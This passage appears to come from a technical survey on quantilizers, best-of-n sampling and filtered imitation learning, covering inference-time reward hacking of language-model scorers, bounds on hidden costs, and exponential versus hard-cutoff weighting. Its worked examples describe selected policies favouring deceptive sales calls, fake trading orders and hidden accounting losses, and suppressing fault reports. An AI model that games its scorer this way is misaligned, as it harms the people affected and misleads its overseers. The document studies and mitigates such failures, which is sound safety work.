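| 0.1% | 3.37 | 0.20 | −6.12 | 3.07 |

The guarantee is highest at about 2 percent for the better scorer and about 10 percent for the worse one. With unrelated errors, stricter filtering keeps helping, and true quality is always 91 percent of the mean score. The two columns for e = 0.3 describe scorers with the same average accuracy, so designers can't tell from a single accuracy figure which column describes their scorer.

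### A limit for every selection method

A cleverer way of using the same scorer can't remove this problem. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study methods that draw answers from a language model, see their scores, and choose one. They compare each method with a target policy, and measure how far the target is from the model by its coverage C, the average density ratio under the target. For a target that keeps a top fraction p, every kept action has a ratio of 1/p, so C = 1/p. They prove that for any method, some combination of true quality, scorer and target exists in which the method falls short of the target by at least

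$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,e^2} \;=\; \frac{e}{4\sqrt{p}}.$$

The result requires C to be at least 16, so p can be at most 6.25 percent. With e = 0.1 and p = 1 percent, the shortfall is at least 0.25.

To see why, suppose a model's answers fall into 100 equally likely groups. Answers in one group are worth 1 and all others are worth 0, but the scorer gives every answer a 0. Its error is again 0.1. A policy that answers only from the good group would have a quality of 1. A method that uses only the scores cannot identify that group. There must be at least one group it picks no more than 1 percent of the time, and if that is the good group, the method falls short of the best policy by at least 0.99.

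The quantilizer comes close to this limit. Its quality is at most 2e/√p below that of any other policy whose density ratios are at most 1/p, which is about twice the shortfall in the example. This is because the quantilizer's average score is at least as high as the other policy's, and the score can understate the other policy's quality by at most e/√p and overstate the quantilizer's by at most the same amount.

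### Why best-of-n rises and then falls

For best-of-n sampling, Huang and colleagues derive a bound with two parts. The first shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second is proportional to e√n and grows without limit, because more draws are also more likely to include a bad answer with a mistakenly high score. This second part is the overstatement e/√p with n in place of 1/p.

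Huang and colleagues observed this rise and fall in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Best-of-n with a small scorer called OASST at first made several language models more accurate. As n increased further, the chosen answers' scores kept rising, but fewer of them were correct.

Their remedy starts from the inequality that produced e/√p. The worst-case overstatement of any policy grows with its average density ratio, so they subtract a penalty for that ratio from the score. (The penalty is a constant β times the chi-squared divergence, which equals half of the average ratio minus one.) The best policy under this penalty gives each action the weight

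$$w(a) = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{U(a)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

with λ set so that the average weight under the original model is 1. Actions below λ get nothing, and above it the weight rises in a straight line. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02, λ is 0.8 and the weights rise from 0 at that score to 10 at the top. The largest ratio is the same as for a top-tenth filter, but the average ratio is 6.7 instead of 10. With e = 0.1, this lowers the worst-case overstatement from 0.32 to 0.26, while the mean score falls only from 0.95 to 0.93.

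To use these weights, the system draws a batch of answers, estimates λ from their scores, and goes through the answers, accepting each with probability proportional to its weight, until it accepts one. Drawing more answers makes the estimate more precise without making the selection stricter, so the guarantee no longer gets worse as n grows.

The table shows the change in accuracy on GSM8K, in percent, for the language model Phi-3-Mini with up to 8,192 draws per problem.

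| Scorer | Size (parameters) | Best-of-n | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest scorer, the method prevented the loss, but its gain was within the margin of error. With the two best scorers, it made almost no difference. These figures use the best β for each case, which designers would have to find by testing. Huang and colleagues suspect that best-of-n did well because answers were either right or wrong, and they expect a larger difference where quality comes in degrees.

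A filter with a fixed p avoids the decline for the same reason as the chi-squared method. Collecting more demonstrations, or drawing more candidates from a clone, locates the cutoff more precisely but doesn't change p. In best-of-n sampling, using more computation means raising n, which also makes the selection stricter. Developers can also train the scorer's errors into a model by using best-of-n outputs as examples for further training. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) mentions that LLaMA 2's developers trained on such outputs.

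An ordinary scorer's errors may be milder than the worst errors its average accuracy allows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tries to take advantage of this by adjusting best-of-n without retraining the scorer.

### Errors near the top of the range

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the decline to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the item is worth. They distinguish four patterns as selection gets stricter. True quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They claim that it never turns more than once, whatever true quality looks like, but this is too broad. (If answers at score percentile u have a true quality of 3.61u − 6.41u² + 3.33u³, best-of-n goes from 0.50 at n = 1 to 0.53 at n = 2, back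 to 0.50 at n = 10, and then up toward 0.53 again.)

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a rule that covers such cases. They plot average true quality against score percentile, and prove that the curve of best-of-n's true quality against n can't change direction more times than this calibration curve. Quality can therefore decline as n grows only if the calibration curve turns downward somewhere. At large n, only the top end of the calibration curve matters. With n = 64, about half of the selected answers come from above the 99th percentile.

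The true benefit of a filter that keeps the top fraction p of demonstrations is the calibration curve's average height over that fraction minus its average height over all demonstrations. If the top 0.1 percent of demonstrations are worthless and the rest of the top tenth are good, a filter that keeps the top tenth loses about 1 percent of its quality, while one that keeps only the top 0.1 percent loses all of it.

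The shape of the curve depends on how often the scorer makes very large errors. A very high score can come from either very good work or a very large error. If errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, huge ones are so rare that good work remains the better explanation, and the curve keeps rising. If errors have heavy tails and quality has an upper limit, a large error becomes the better explanation, and the quality of the highest-scoring work falls back to the overall average. It can fall below the average if the scorer makes its largest errors on bad work. In simulations with up to 512 draws, Gui, Shao and colleagues found that quality rose and then fell in all 24 settings with the heaviest tails, and in none where the errors were normal and unrelated to quality. Quality also fell in four settings where the errors were normal but largest on bad work. A closer correlation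 between score and quality delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

They then tested 13 learned scorers on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each prompt from several language models. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the eighth of answers that the scorer rated highest was at least as good as the average. In the other six, all in code generation, it was worse. With the worst of those scorers, choosing the highest-rated of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points. Nemotron-340B, a scorer about fifty times larger, lowered it by about 8 points.

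Anyone who filters human demonstrations can check for such losses at little cost by having careful reviewers grade 100 recordings that passed the filter and 100 chosen at random. If about half of the recordings are good, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the check would probably reveal a 17-point loss but could easily miss a 3-point one. Gui, Shao and colleagues also found that a scorer's general accuracy at ranking answers predicted trouble almost as well as their measurements on the top-scoring answers did, so designers who can't afford this check can still learn something from ordinary accuracy tests.

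Training a scorer on more data justifies a stricter filter, though the gains come slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study scorers trained on M comparisons between pairs of answers, and limit the policy's KL divergence to K. They find that the gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

In tests of the formula, a scorer with 70 billion parameters replaced human judgment, and much smaller scorers were trained on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results.

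Since a filter's divergence is log(1/p), K should grow with log M. Under the theory behind the formula, filtering ten times as strictly takes between ten and a hundred times as many comparisons. Filtering more strictly than the comparisons support adds risk without adding quality. Doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, so a team that started with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

### When a high score requires a high cost

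Filtering can also fail because the base distribution contains no harmless way to score well. Suppose two firms each record 10,000 sales calls and score them by the value of the sale. Both have 50 deceptive calls that each score 80 and cause 500 in hidden damage. The first firm also has 950 calls by skilled staff that each score 50 and cause no damage. All other calls at both firms score 10 and are harmless.

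| Fraction kept | First firm: mean score | First firm: hidden cost | First firm: real worth | Second firm: real worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.2 | 2.5 | 11.7 | 7.9 |
| 50% | 18.3 | 5 | 13.3 | 5.7 |
| 10% | 51.5 | 25 | 26.5 | −11.5 |
| 0.5% | 80 | 500 | −420 | −420 |

At the first firm, keeping the top tenth of calls works well because it keeps all the skilled ones. Keeping half leaves too many mediocre calls, and keeping half a percent leaves only deceptive ones. At the second firm, deception is the only way to get a high score, and every filter does worse than plain imitation. The cost bound holds exactly in every row for both firms, but the second firm needs a different score.

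An alternative filter keeps every call that scores within a certain distance of the best one. This avoids keeping mediocre calls, but makes it more likely that the filter keeps only harmful ones. At the first firm, a filter that keeps calls scoring within 10 percent of the maximum keeps only the 50 deceptive calls.

A cap on the score works better. If the first firm counts any sale above 50 as 50, the deceptive calls tie with the skilled ones, and a filter that breaks ties at random can't favor the deceptive calls. Even at p = 0.5 percent, about 5 percent of the kept calls are deceptive, and real worth stays at 26.5 instead of falling to −420. The cap doesn't help the second firm, because no harmless call there scores 50. That firm could try to create a harmless way to sell well, perhaps by letting staff offer discounts, and then record new calls.

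### Dropping the very top

The first firm would do better still by discarding its 50 highest-scoring calls and keeping the next 1,000. These are the 950 skilled calls and 50 ordinary ones, with a real worth of 48. The cost bound still has a factor of 10, since the proof allows any kept set with a probability of 10 percent. (If the firm kept only the band between the 90th and 99th percentiles, p would be 9 percent and the factor 11.1.)

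When an opponent can place hidden costs anywhere, dropping the highest-scoring actions only lowers the score. Gillen's argument for dropping them anyway assumes more detailed knowledge of the scorer. His scorer gives each action a probability distribution over its possible true values instead of a single number. Designers test these distributions on ordinary human actions to obtain a limit on the average log loss, which is large when the scorer gave the true value a low probability. The cost bound then limits the average log loss on the selected actions. The designers choose the distribution of actions that does best when an opponent picks the worst case within this limit.

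Suppose the scorer estimates one action's value at 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and another's at 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With normal distributions, a true value of 0.5 for both would add 0.5 to the log loss for the first action and 18 for the second. An opponent who can add only a limited amount of log loss can therefore lower the value of the uncertain action more easily, and the designers may do better to leave that action out, although it has the higher score. In some of Gillen's small computed examples, the best distribution leaves out the top of the range because the estimates there are too noisy. If designers know only the average size of the scorer's errors, an error counts the same against the opponent's limit wherever it occurs, and the best choice is always an ordinary quantilizer.

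Gillen also sets p from the measured reliability, so a better scorer leads to stricter selection. This requires test actions with known true values, but designers have few of those near the top of the range, where they would be most useful.

Excluding the highest-scoring actions won't help if the scorer's errors start at lower scores. In the discussion under *Explained simply quantilizers*, one commenter suggests sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles, and another expects that this band would usually contain bad actions too. *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart* (2023), from a project at AI Safety Camp, includes an example with several separate sources of error in which true quality falls and recovers more than once as the score rises, so a cut at the top would leave in the earlier dips.

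Whether to cut off the highest-scoring actions also depends on the task. According to an answer under *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, the cut is fine for a job such as stacking blocks, where a 99th-percentile performance is good enough and most of the danger lies in rare actions that score even higher. For a goal such as curing cancer, which no ordinary human action achieves, the cut may remove the useful actions.

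Someone who knew exactly how the errors and true values were distributed would have no reason to sample, because they could calculate the best percentile and always act there. Another answer in the same discussion warns that small mistakes in those distributions can change the result a great deal. The AI Safety Camp team similarly concluded that maximizing expected value is always best with correct beliefs about the scorer's errors, but that a maximizer with slightly wrong beliefs again selects the actions it overrates.

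## Hard cutoffs compared with exponential weights

A filter counts each demonstration fully or not at all, so one just above the cut counts as much as the very best. Exponential reweighting, the most common alternative, keeps every demonstration but weights it by the exponential of its score. This changes the human distribution D to

$$Q_T(a) = \frac{D(a)\,e^{U(a)/T}}{Z},$$

where Z is the average of $e^{U/T}$ under D and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature, T, sets how strongly the score counts. Every T points of extra score multiply an action's weight by e, or about 2.7. At a very high temperature $Q_T$ is almost the same as D, and as T approaches zero it settles on the best-scoring action that people take.

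To train with these weights, designers multiply each demonstration's behavior cloning loss by its weight. *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a general form of this loss, in which a weight between 0 and 1 sets how strongly to imitate each example.

The standard exponential version is advantage-weighted regression, which Peng, Kumar and colleagues introduced for reinforcement learning in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019). One model learns to predict the average return from each state. A second model then clones the recorded actions, weighting each by $e^{A/T}$, where A is the action's advantage over that average. Subtracting the average divides all the weights in a state by the same number, so it doesn't change the ideal policy there. But without the subtraction, states where every action leads to a high return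 would get most of the training weight. Performance fell noticeably when Peng and colleagues left this step out. They also trained policies on fixed datasets of a million time steps, recorded from programs that controlled simulated robots. The policies did about as well as those programs or better.

### The highest score for a given divergence

Exponential weights and hard cutoffs are each the best solution to a different problem. The cutoff gives the highest average score for a given cap on the density ratio, as the section on the cost bound showed. Exponential weights give the highest average score for a given KL divergence. Peng and colleagues derive this with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter argument. For any distribution S, writing out KL(S‖$Q_T$) and rearranging gives

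$$\mathbb{E}_S[U] = T\,\big(\log Z + \mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,D) - \mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,Q_T)\big).$$

If S has the same divergence from D as $Q_T$ does, the first two terms in the brackets are fixed. The last divergence is never negative and is zero only when S is $Q_T$, so no other distribution with the same divergence from D scores as high.

In the trading example, exponential weighting with a temperature of about 25.8 gives the same average profit as the quantilizer with p = 0.2, which is 39.5. Its divergence is lower, at 0.54 nats compared with 1.61 for the quantilizer. But the exponentially weighted trader floods the exchange with fake orders on 18 percent of days, compared with 5 percent for the quantilizer. Its average hidden cost is about 39, almost as much as its profit, compared with 14 for the quantilizer.

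### The two rules on normal scores

Suppose human scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top tenth has a mean of 1.755. Exponential weights move the whole bell curve up by 1/T without changing its shape, so a temperature of 0.57 gives the same mean. The divergence is 1.755²/2 = 1.54 nats, and an action with score u has a density ratio of $e^{1.755u - 1.54}$.

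The two rules also differ in how much data they leave. For weights $w_i$, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted demonstrations that would give the same statistical precision. For a filter, it is the number of demonstrations kept.

| | Top-10% filter | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 1.755 | 1.755 |
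| KL divergence (nats) | 2.30 | 1.54 |
| Density ratio at a score of 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Density ratio at a score of 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Density ratio at a score of 2 | 10 | 7.2 |
| Density ratio at a score of 3 | 10 | 41 |
| Density ratio at a score of 4 | 10 | 240 |
| Largest density ratio | 10 | No limit |
| Effective sample size | 10% | 4.6% |

About a third of the exponentially weighted policy's actions score too low to pass the filter. Another third score above 2.19, where the density ratio exceeds 10, while only 1.4 percent of human actions score that high. If all the hidden cost came from actions above a score of 4, which people take about 3 times in 100,000, exponential weights would multiply the expected cost by about 390.

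Designers could also give the exponential weights the filter's full 2.30 nats. The mean score would rise to 2.15, but the effective sample size would drop to 1 percent of the demonstrations, or ten out of 1,000.

Large weights also give the scorer's mistakes more influence. The average density ratio, which the chi-squared method from the previous section penalizes, is one divided by the effective fraction of the sample. This ratio is 10 for the filter and about 22 for the exponential weights with the same mean score. If e is the scorer's root-mean-square error on human behavior, the scorer can overstate quality by up to 3.2e under the filter and 4.7e under the exponential weights.

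Exponential weights are safer than hard cutoffs in one respect, because they never remove a behavior completely. If stopping to report a fault always puts a worker one standard deviation below average, exponential weights keep about one in 27 instances of stopping to report. That is a large loss, but someone watching the system could still notice the habit and ask why it had become so rare.

### Scores, ranks and outliers

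A temperature has no meaning without the units of the score. If the trading firm measured scores in dollars instead of thousands of dollars and left T at 25.8, the policy would flood the exchange every day. If it used millions, the policy would be almost a plain clone. A filter depends only on ranks, so it would keep the same recordings in any of these units, or under any other score that preserves the order, such as the logarithm of each trader's final wealth.

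In robotics, the spread of scores varies between tasks even when the units are the same. Tang, He and colleagues point out in *AWLS* (2026) that a temperature suited to one task can produce almost equal weights on another. On a third, it can put nearly all the weight in a training batch on one example, or produce numbers too large for the computer to store.

A single wrong score can cause the same collapse. Suppose 999 demonstrations have normal scores, and a recording fault gives one other demonstration a score of 10. At a temperature of 0.57, that demonstration gets 99.99 percent of the total weight. Even a mistaken score of 5 would give it about 58 percent. In either case, a top-tenth filter would give the demonstration 1 percent, the same as each of the other 99 that the filter keeps.

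But ranks discard information that may be useful. If a few demonstrations are far better than the rest of the top tenth, the filter can't give them more influence. If two nearly equal demonstrations fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, it keeps one and discards the other. Zhou and Levine (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* that this loss of information explains why an earlier method, which sorted actions into good and bad, usually performed worse.

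A compromise is to apply the exponential to each demonstration's percentile instead of its score. Gui and colleagues prove that this gives the highest possible win rate for a given KL divergence, where the win rate is the chance of outscoring a random draw from the original distribution. When the weights are set to match the top-tenth filter's mean percentile of 95, they have a KL divergence of 2.00 nats, compared with 2.30 for the filter, and the same effective sample size. Because percentiles stop at 100, the weights are also capped, at 20, which is twice the filter's cap.

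### What clipping restores

Peng and colleagues found that weights occasionally became large enough to make training unstable, so they clipped the weights at a chosen maximum. Clipping also restores the cost bound, with p replaced by the average weight divided by the largest weight, as in Gillen's version of the proof.

Designers who want to cap the density ratio at 1/p and also penalize KL divergence can do no better than a clipped exponential. The best policy is

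$$Q(a) = D(a)\,\min\!\left(\frac{1}{p},\; e^{(U(a)-\lambda)/T}\right),$$

with λ set so that the probabilities add up to 1. Lowering T makes this a hard cutoff, and raising the cap makes it an ordinary exponential.

With normal scores, a temperature of 0.57 and a cap of 10, the mean score is 1.39, the divergence is 1.03 nats and the effective sample size is 21 percent. Unclipped weights with the same divergence would reach a mean of 1.44, so the cap lowers the mean by only 0.05. A filter with a mean of 1.39 would keep about the top 20 percent and have a higher divergence, 1.6 nats. Its worst case would still be better, because its cap would be 5 instead of 10.

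*Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a 2026 robotics competition, describes drawing each video frame for training with a probability proportional to $e^A$, where the advantage A is clipped to between −2 and 2. On average this has the same effect as weighting the loss, but the computer rarely loads frames that hardly count. If the advantages were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, no frame would appear more than about 4.7 times as often as in the original data, which is roughly the cap of a filter that keeps the top 21 percent.

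Tang and colleagues rescale the advantages in each training batch to run from 0 to 1 before applying the exponential. With their settings, the largest weight in a batch is at most 20 times the smallest, and a batch of 256 examples always has an effective sample size of at least 46. One greatly overrated example can take at most 7 percent of the batch's weight. But that example also pushes the other rescaled advantages close together, so the policy learns from the rest of the batch almost as if those examples were equally good.

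Where a method clips its weights matters most at low temperatures. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning*, note that as the temperature falls, clipped advantage weights turn into a filter that keeps every action better than average and discards the rest. If half of what people do in a situation is better than average, this filter has a cap of 2. If people usually do the same mediocre thing and do something better one time in a hundred, the cap is 100. Designers who choose a temperature and a maximum weight may not realize that they are also choosing p, and that it can differ in every situation.

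Clipping the scores themselves also limits the weights, but it changes the system's objective. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose designers clip its profits and losses to a fixed range when scoring it, which leaves the agent no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

Zhou and Levine avoid large training weights by conditioning a model on each action's advantage. The model turns random noise into an action in small steps, and at each step they push it toward the action it would produce for a high advantage and away from the one it would produce for a low advantage. In theory, the result is the exponentially weighted policy, so its density ratios still have no cap. The method also depends on the model responding to the advantage it receives. In models trained the usual way, raising the requested advantage from low to high changed the action less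 than half as much as drawing new noise did.

### When a KL limit controls hidden cost

Without clipping, only the KL divergence limits how far exponential weights can raise hidden cost. Whether that is enough depends on how common very large costs are in human behavior. Replacing U with c and T with 1/t in the earlier equation, and dropping the last term, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_S[c] \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,D) + \log \mathbb{E}_D\!\left[e^{tc}\right]}{t}$$

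for any positive t. The bound is useful if the average of $e^{tc}$ is finite for some t, as it is when costs have light tails. Suppose costs follow an exponential distribution, so that each further dollar of damage makes an accident rarer by the same factor. A divergence of 1.54 nats can then raise the average cost at most 3.9 times, and 2.30 nats at most 4.9 times. This is tighter than the top-tenth filter's general limit of 10, but it holds only for costs with this distribution.

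With heavy tails, the average of $e^{tc}$ is infinite for every positive t, and the inequality gives no limit. Kwa and colleagues show how a policy can exploit this. It picks a large cost t and raises the probability of costs above t to m/t. The average cost is then at least m, while the divergence is at most

$$\frac{m}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P_D(c>t)}.$$

Suppose the probability of a cost above t is 1/t² for every t above 1, so that the average human cost is 2. A policy can raise the average to at least 100 by making costs above t more likely, which takes at most 0.18 nats of divergence if t is 10,000 and at most 0.003 nats if t is a million. If the probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same formula would give 100 nats for any t, so aiming at rarer disasters would not lower the figure. The million-dollar accident in the section on divergence is an example of the first case.

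Exponential weights won't necessarily use their divergence this way, since they make an action more likely only if it scores well. The danger is greatest when profit and damage grow together. Another problem is that when scores have a heavy upper tail, Z is infinite at every temperature, so $Q_T$ doesn't exist. Kwa and colleagues mention that financial returns are known to have heavy tails. Any finite set of recordings still produces weights, but the few most profitable trades will tend to dominate them.

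The filter's cost bound holds however heavy the tails of the scorer's errors are, but heavy-tailed errors can still cancel the benefit of a very strict filter, as the previous section explained. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can happen when the errors are independent of true quality.

Tests of two models that rate a language model's answers found mostly light-tailed scores, though one scorer's results on random text were ambiguous. The tests also included a search for text that one of the scorers would greatly overrate. A policy that produced the best text from this search 1 percent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. A filter with the same divergence would keep one answer in about 630,000 and raise the average score far more. These results are mildly reassuring about scorers of this type, but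 they provide little evidence about hidden costs, which these scorers don't measure. Crashes and industrial accidents may well have heavier tails than ratings of text.

### Comparisons on the same data

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared a hard cutoff with exponential weights on a standard collection of simulated control tasks. Their filter estimates a separate cutoff for each state by sampling actions from a clone, so it keeps roughly the same fraction of actions in every state. They clipped the exponential weights at 100 and tried four settings of each method. The table gives the average of each method's best scores.

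| Tasks | Exponential weights | Hard cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, running and hopping (12 datasets) | 58.4 | 60.0 |
| Mazes, one round of improvement (6 datasets) | 23.9 | 28.7 |
| Mazes, many rounds (6 datasets) | 22.0 | 50.4 |

The cutoff scored higher than the exponential weights on nine of the twelve movement datasets, though often only slightly. In the last row, most of the difference comes from two medium-sized mazes, where the cutoff scored about 60 and the exponential weights scored almost nothing. Brandfonbrener and colleagues chose a hard cutoff partly because earlier research had found that weighting examples has little effect on large, flexible neural networks. A network that can fit every example will also fit the low-weight ones unless a cutoff removes them.

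More recent results are mixed. *SPAR* (2026) compares the two approaches within a single robot-learning method and finds the better choice depends on the task. Its published ablation gives four scores for exponential weights at a temperature of 0.3 and four for a hard filter at 1.0. The hard filter did better on two (101.9 against 94.9, and 96.1 against 88.4), and the exponential weights did better on the other two (76.2 against 65.5, and 71.0 against 40). The temperatures differ, so this isn't a clean comparison. *SPAR* attributes the better performance of exponential weights in a large maze to mediocre moves that connect good stretches of a route. A filter can delete these moves when their estimated advantage falls below the threshold.

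*Learning Multimodal One-step Flow Policy via Value-weighted Optimal Transport* (2026) compares two kinds of soft weight. One grows exponentially, without limit, with how much better the recorded action is than the current policy's choice. The other rises with the same difference but levels off at 1. Over ten tasks, the exponential weight averaged 52.5 and the limited weight 57.3, although the exponential did better on some tasks. The limited weight resembles a filter with a gradual cutoff, so the result suggests that bounding the influence of the best-looking examples can improve performance as well as safety.

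All of these experiments measured task scores, and none measured a hidden cost. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also had their policies always take the most likely action, so the cap of 1/p no longer holds.

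## Selecting whole trajectories compared with selecting single actions

Tasks such as driving a delivery route or keeping a firm's accounts require many actions in a row, so designers have to choose whether the filter ranks each action against others people take in the same situation or ranks whole attempts by their outcomes. The same p can allow a small departure from human behavior in one design and a very large one in the other.

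### How small departures multiply

The probability of a trajectory is a product over its steps. Each step contributes the chance that the environment produces the situation $s_t$ and the chance that the person or the clone then takes the action $a_t$. A clone changes only the actions, so the environment's chances cancel in the density ratio. If the filter keeps the top fraction p at each of T steps, then

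$$\frac{Q(\text{trajectory})}{D(\text{trajectory})} = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Q(a_t \mid s_t)}{D(a_t \mid s_t)} \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{T}.$$

Keeping the better half of human actions at each of 20 steps can make a trajectory up to 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as it is among people. If the kept actions make up exactly half of the human probability at every step, an ideal clone takes each of them exactly twice as often as people do, so every trajectory it produces reaches this limit. The clone always makes 20 better-half choices in a row, which people do about once in a million attempts.

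Suppose an accountant can postpone recording a loss, which makes that week's result look better. Human accountants do this in half of all weeks, deciding independently each week. A few postponements do no damage, but 20 in a row bankrupt the firm. With human accountants, this happens in about one in a million 20-week periods. A filter that keeps the better-looking half of each week's choices keeps only postponements, so a clone trained on them bankrupts the firm every time.

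To hold a 20-step task to a total ratio of 10 with equal filtering at every step, the filter must keep at least $10^{-1/20}$, or 89 percent, of behavior at each step, so it can discard only the worst 11 percent of actions. With 100 steps it can discard 2.3 percent, and with 1,000 steps 0.23 percent. In the 20-step task, designers could instead keep only the best 10 percent of actions at one important decision and leave the other 19 decisions unfiltered.

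Under the same cap, ranking whole attempts raises the total score more than ranking single actions does. The table is for a hypothetical task in which each of 20 steps adds an independent, normally distributed amount, with a standard deviation of 1, to the total score.

| Filter | Cap on the ratio for the whole task | Gain in total score |
|---|---|---|
| Top half of actions at every step | about 1,000,000 | 16.0 |
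| Top 89% of actions at every step | 10 | 4.2 |
| Top 10% of whole attempts | 10 | 7.8 |

Even the last row is a modest improvement of 0.39 standard deviations per step, compared with 1.755 for a top-tenth filter on a single-step task. With a fixed cap on the whole task, the gain per step therefore shrinks as tasks get longer.

Filtering each action at p raises the total expected harm by a factor of at most 1/p, however many steps there are, if each step causes its own harm and earlier actions don't affect later situations. This is because the bound holds for each step, and the total is the sum of the steps. Taylor analyzed sequences of independent games of this kind. A clerk answering 20 unrelated letters meets these conditions, but a driver doesn't, because choosing the faster option at every junction can take the car to places and speeds that people rarely reach, where the recordings contain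 little evidence about harm.

### Filtering action by action

Quantile filtered imitation learning (QFIL), the hard-cutoff method compared at the end of the previous section, ranks single actions. The recordings contain only the rewards received along the way, so QFIL has to estimate a score for each action. This score is the action value, v(s, a), which is the total future reward if someone takes action a in situation s and then continues as the demonstrators do.

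A neural network learns these values from pairs of consecutive steps. Suppose that a person took action a in situation s, received reward r, and then took action a′ in situation s′. Training adjusts the network to reduce

$$\big(v(s,a) - r - \gamma\,v(s',a')\big)^2,$$

where γ, set to 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The value of the first action thus moves toward the reward it earned plus the value of what the person did next. Researchers call this method SARSA, after the sequence of state, action, reward, state and action.

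QFIL also trains a clone on all the data. For each recorded situation, it draws 100 actions from this clone, looks up their values, and finds the cutoff for the top fraction p. The recorded action stays in the training set if its value is above the cutoff. For example, if a driver overtook a truck and 93 of the 100 sampled actions have lower values than overtaking, a filter with p = 0.1 keeps the overtaking. The sampled actions only set the cutoff, so the final policy learns from actions that people took.

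Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the resulting policy outscores the demonstrators. The bound is the improvement predicted from the estimated values, minus three error terms. The first, for errors in the values, is at most a multiple of e/√p, as in the earlier analysis of wrong scorers. The second is the imitation error multiplied by 1/p. The third accounts for the change in which situations the policy encounters, and it grows with the fraction discarded and with 1/(1 − γ).

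The third allowance is so large that the theorem gives little practical assurance. With γ = 0.99, even with perfect values and perfect imitation, the theorem can guarantee an improvement only if the filter discards less than about 0.5 percent of actions. The experiments discarded between 50 and 99 percent. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect the bound to be much too pessimistic, and a standard argument supports them. If the values are exact, taking a better-than-average action at one step and imitating the demonstrators afterward outperforms the demonstrators, and doing the same at every later step can only help further. The theorem and this argument concern only the measured score, so the general limit on hidden cost is still (1/p)ᵀ.

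The experiments also included clones of the highest-scoring whole attempts, so the two designs can be compared directly. The figures are average scores on the tasks from the previous section.

| Tasks | Clone of all data | Clone of the best attempts | QFIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, running and hopping (12 datasets) | 36.5 | 55.9 | 60.0 |
| Mazes, one round of improvement (6 datasets) | 19.1 | 20.7 | 28.7 |

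QFIL scored higher than selecting whole attempts in ten of the twelve movement datasets. Selecting whole attempts still achieved most of QFIL's gain on the movement datasets, but almost none of it in the mazes.

### Combining parts of different attempts

One reason is that an attempt can have a low total reward even when part of it was good. In a later paper, Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested methods on recordings of a random walk in a navigation task, with a reward of 1 inside a goal area and −1 in a ring around it. Walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so they tended to have lower totals than walks that stayed away. Methods that condition on a high total never learned to score above zero. A method that learned the value of single actions did much better.

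Another reason is that the best route may not appear in any single recording. Suppose couriers from a northern depot sometimes drive to a certain junction, but always take the slow road from there and arrive late. Couriers from a southern depot pass the same junction, always take the fast road, and arrive on time. A good northern route would combine the northern couriers' drive to the junction with the southern couriers' fast road. But a filter that keeps only punctual deliveries removes all the northern ones, so its clone has no example of how to leave the northern depot.

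In a single round, QFIL finds only the second half of the route. It would take the fast road at the junction, but it gives no value to heading to the junction from the north, because every northern courier who did so was late. A second round calculates values for the improved policy, which takes the fast road, so the first half of the route becomes worthwhile too. This probably explains part of QFIL's large gain from repeated rounds in the mazes, though the theorem covers only a single round.

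Selecting single actions can combine parts of different human trajectories into one that nobody has followed, and some combinations are dangerous. Suppose half of a hospital's doctors give drug X on the first day and nothing on the second, while the other half give nothing on the first day and drug Y on the second. The drugs are harmful together. A clone whose only input is the day gives both drugs to a quarter of patients, even without filtering. The product formula doesn't reveal this problem because it compares the policy with an imaginary doctor who also decides by the day alone.

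Showing the clone what happened earlier prevents this, but it can also prevent useful combinations. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a dataset in which some recordings went from the start toward the top of a simulated room and others went from the left side to the goal. A model that saw only the current position could combine the two kinds of recording. A model that also saw the history failed completely, because every recording that began at the start continued to the top.

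### Successful attempts and their luck

Ranking whole attempts by outcome seems to avoid the compounding that comes from selecting each action separately. If an attempt passes with probability p, no trajectory is more than 1/p times as common in the kept data as before. However, this ranking also favors attempts that benefited from chance events in the environment. The clone can't choose those events, so the bound may not hold for its own trajectories.

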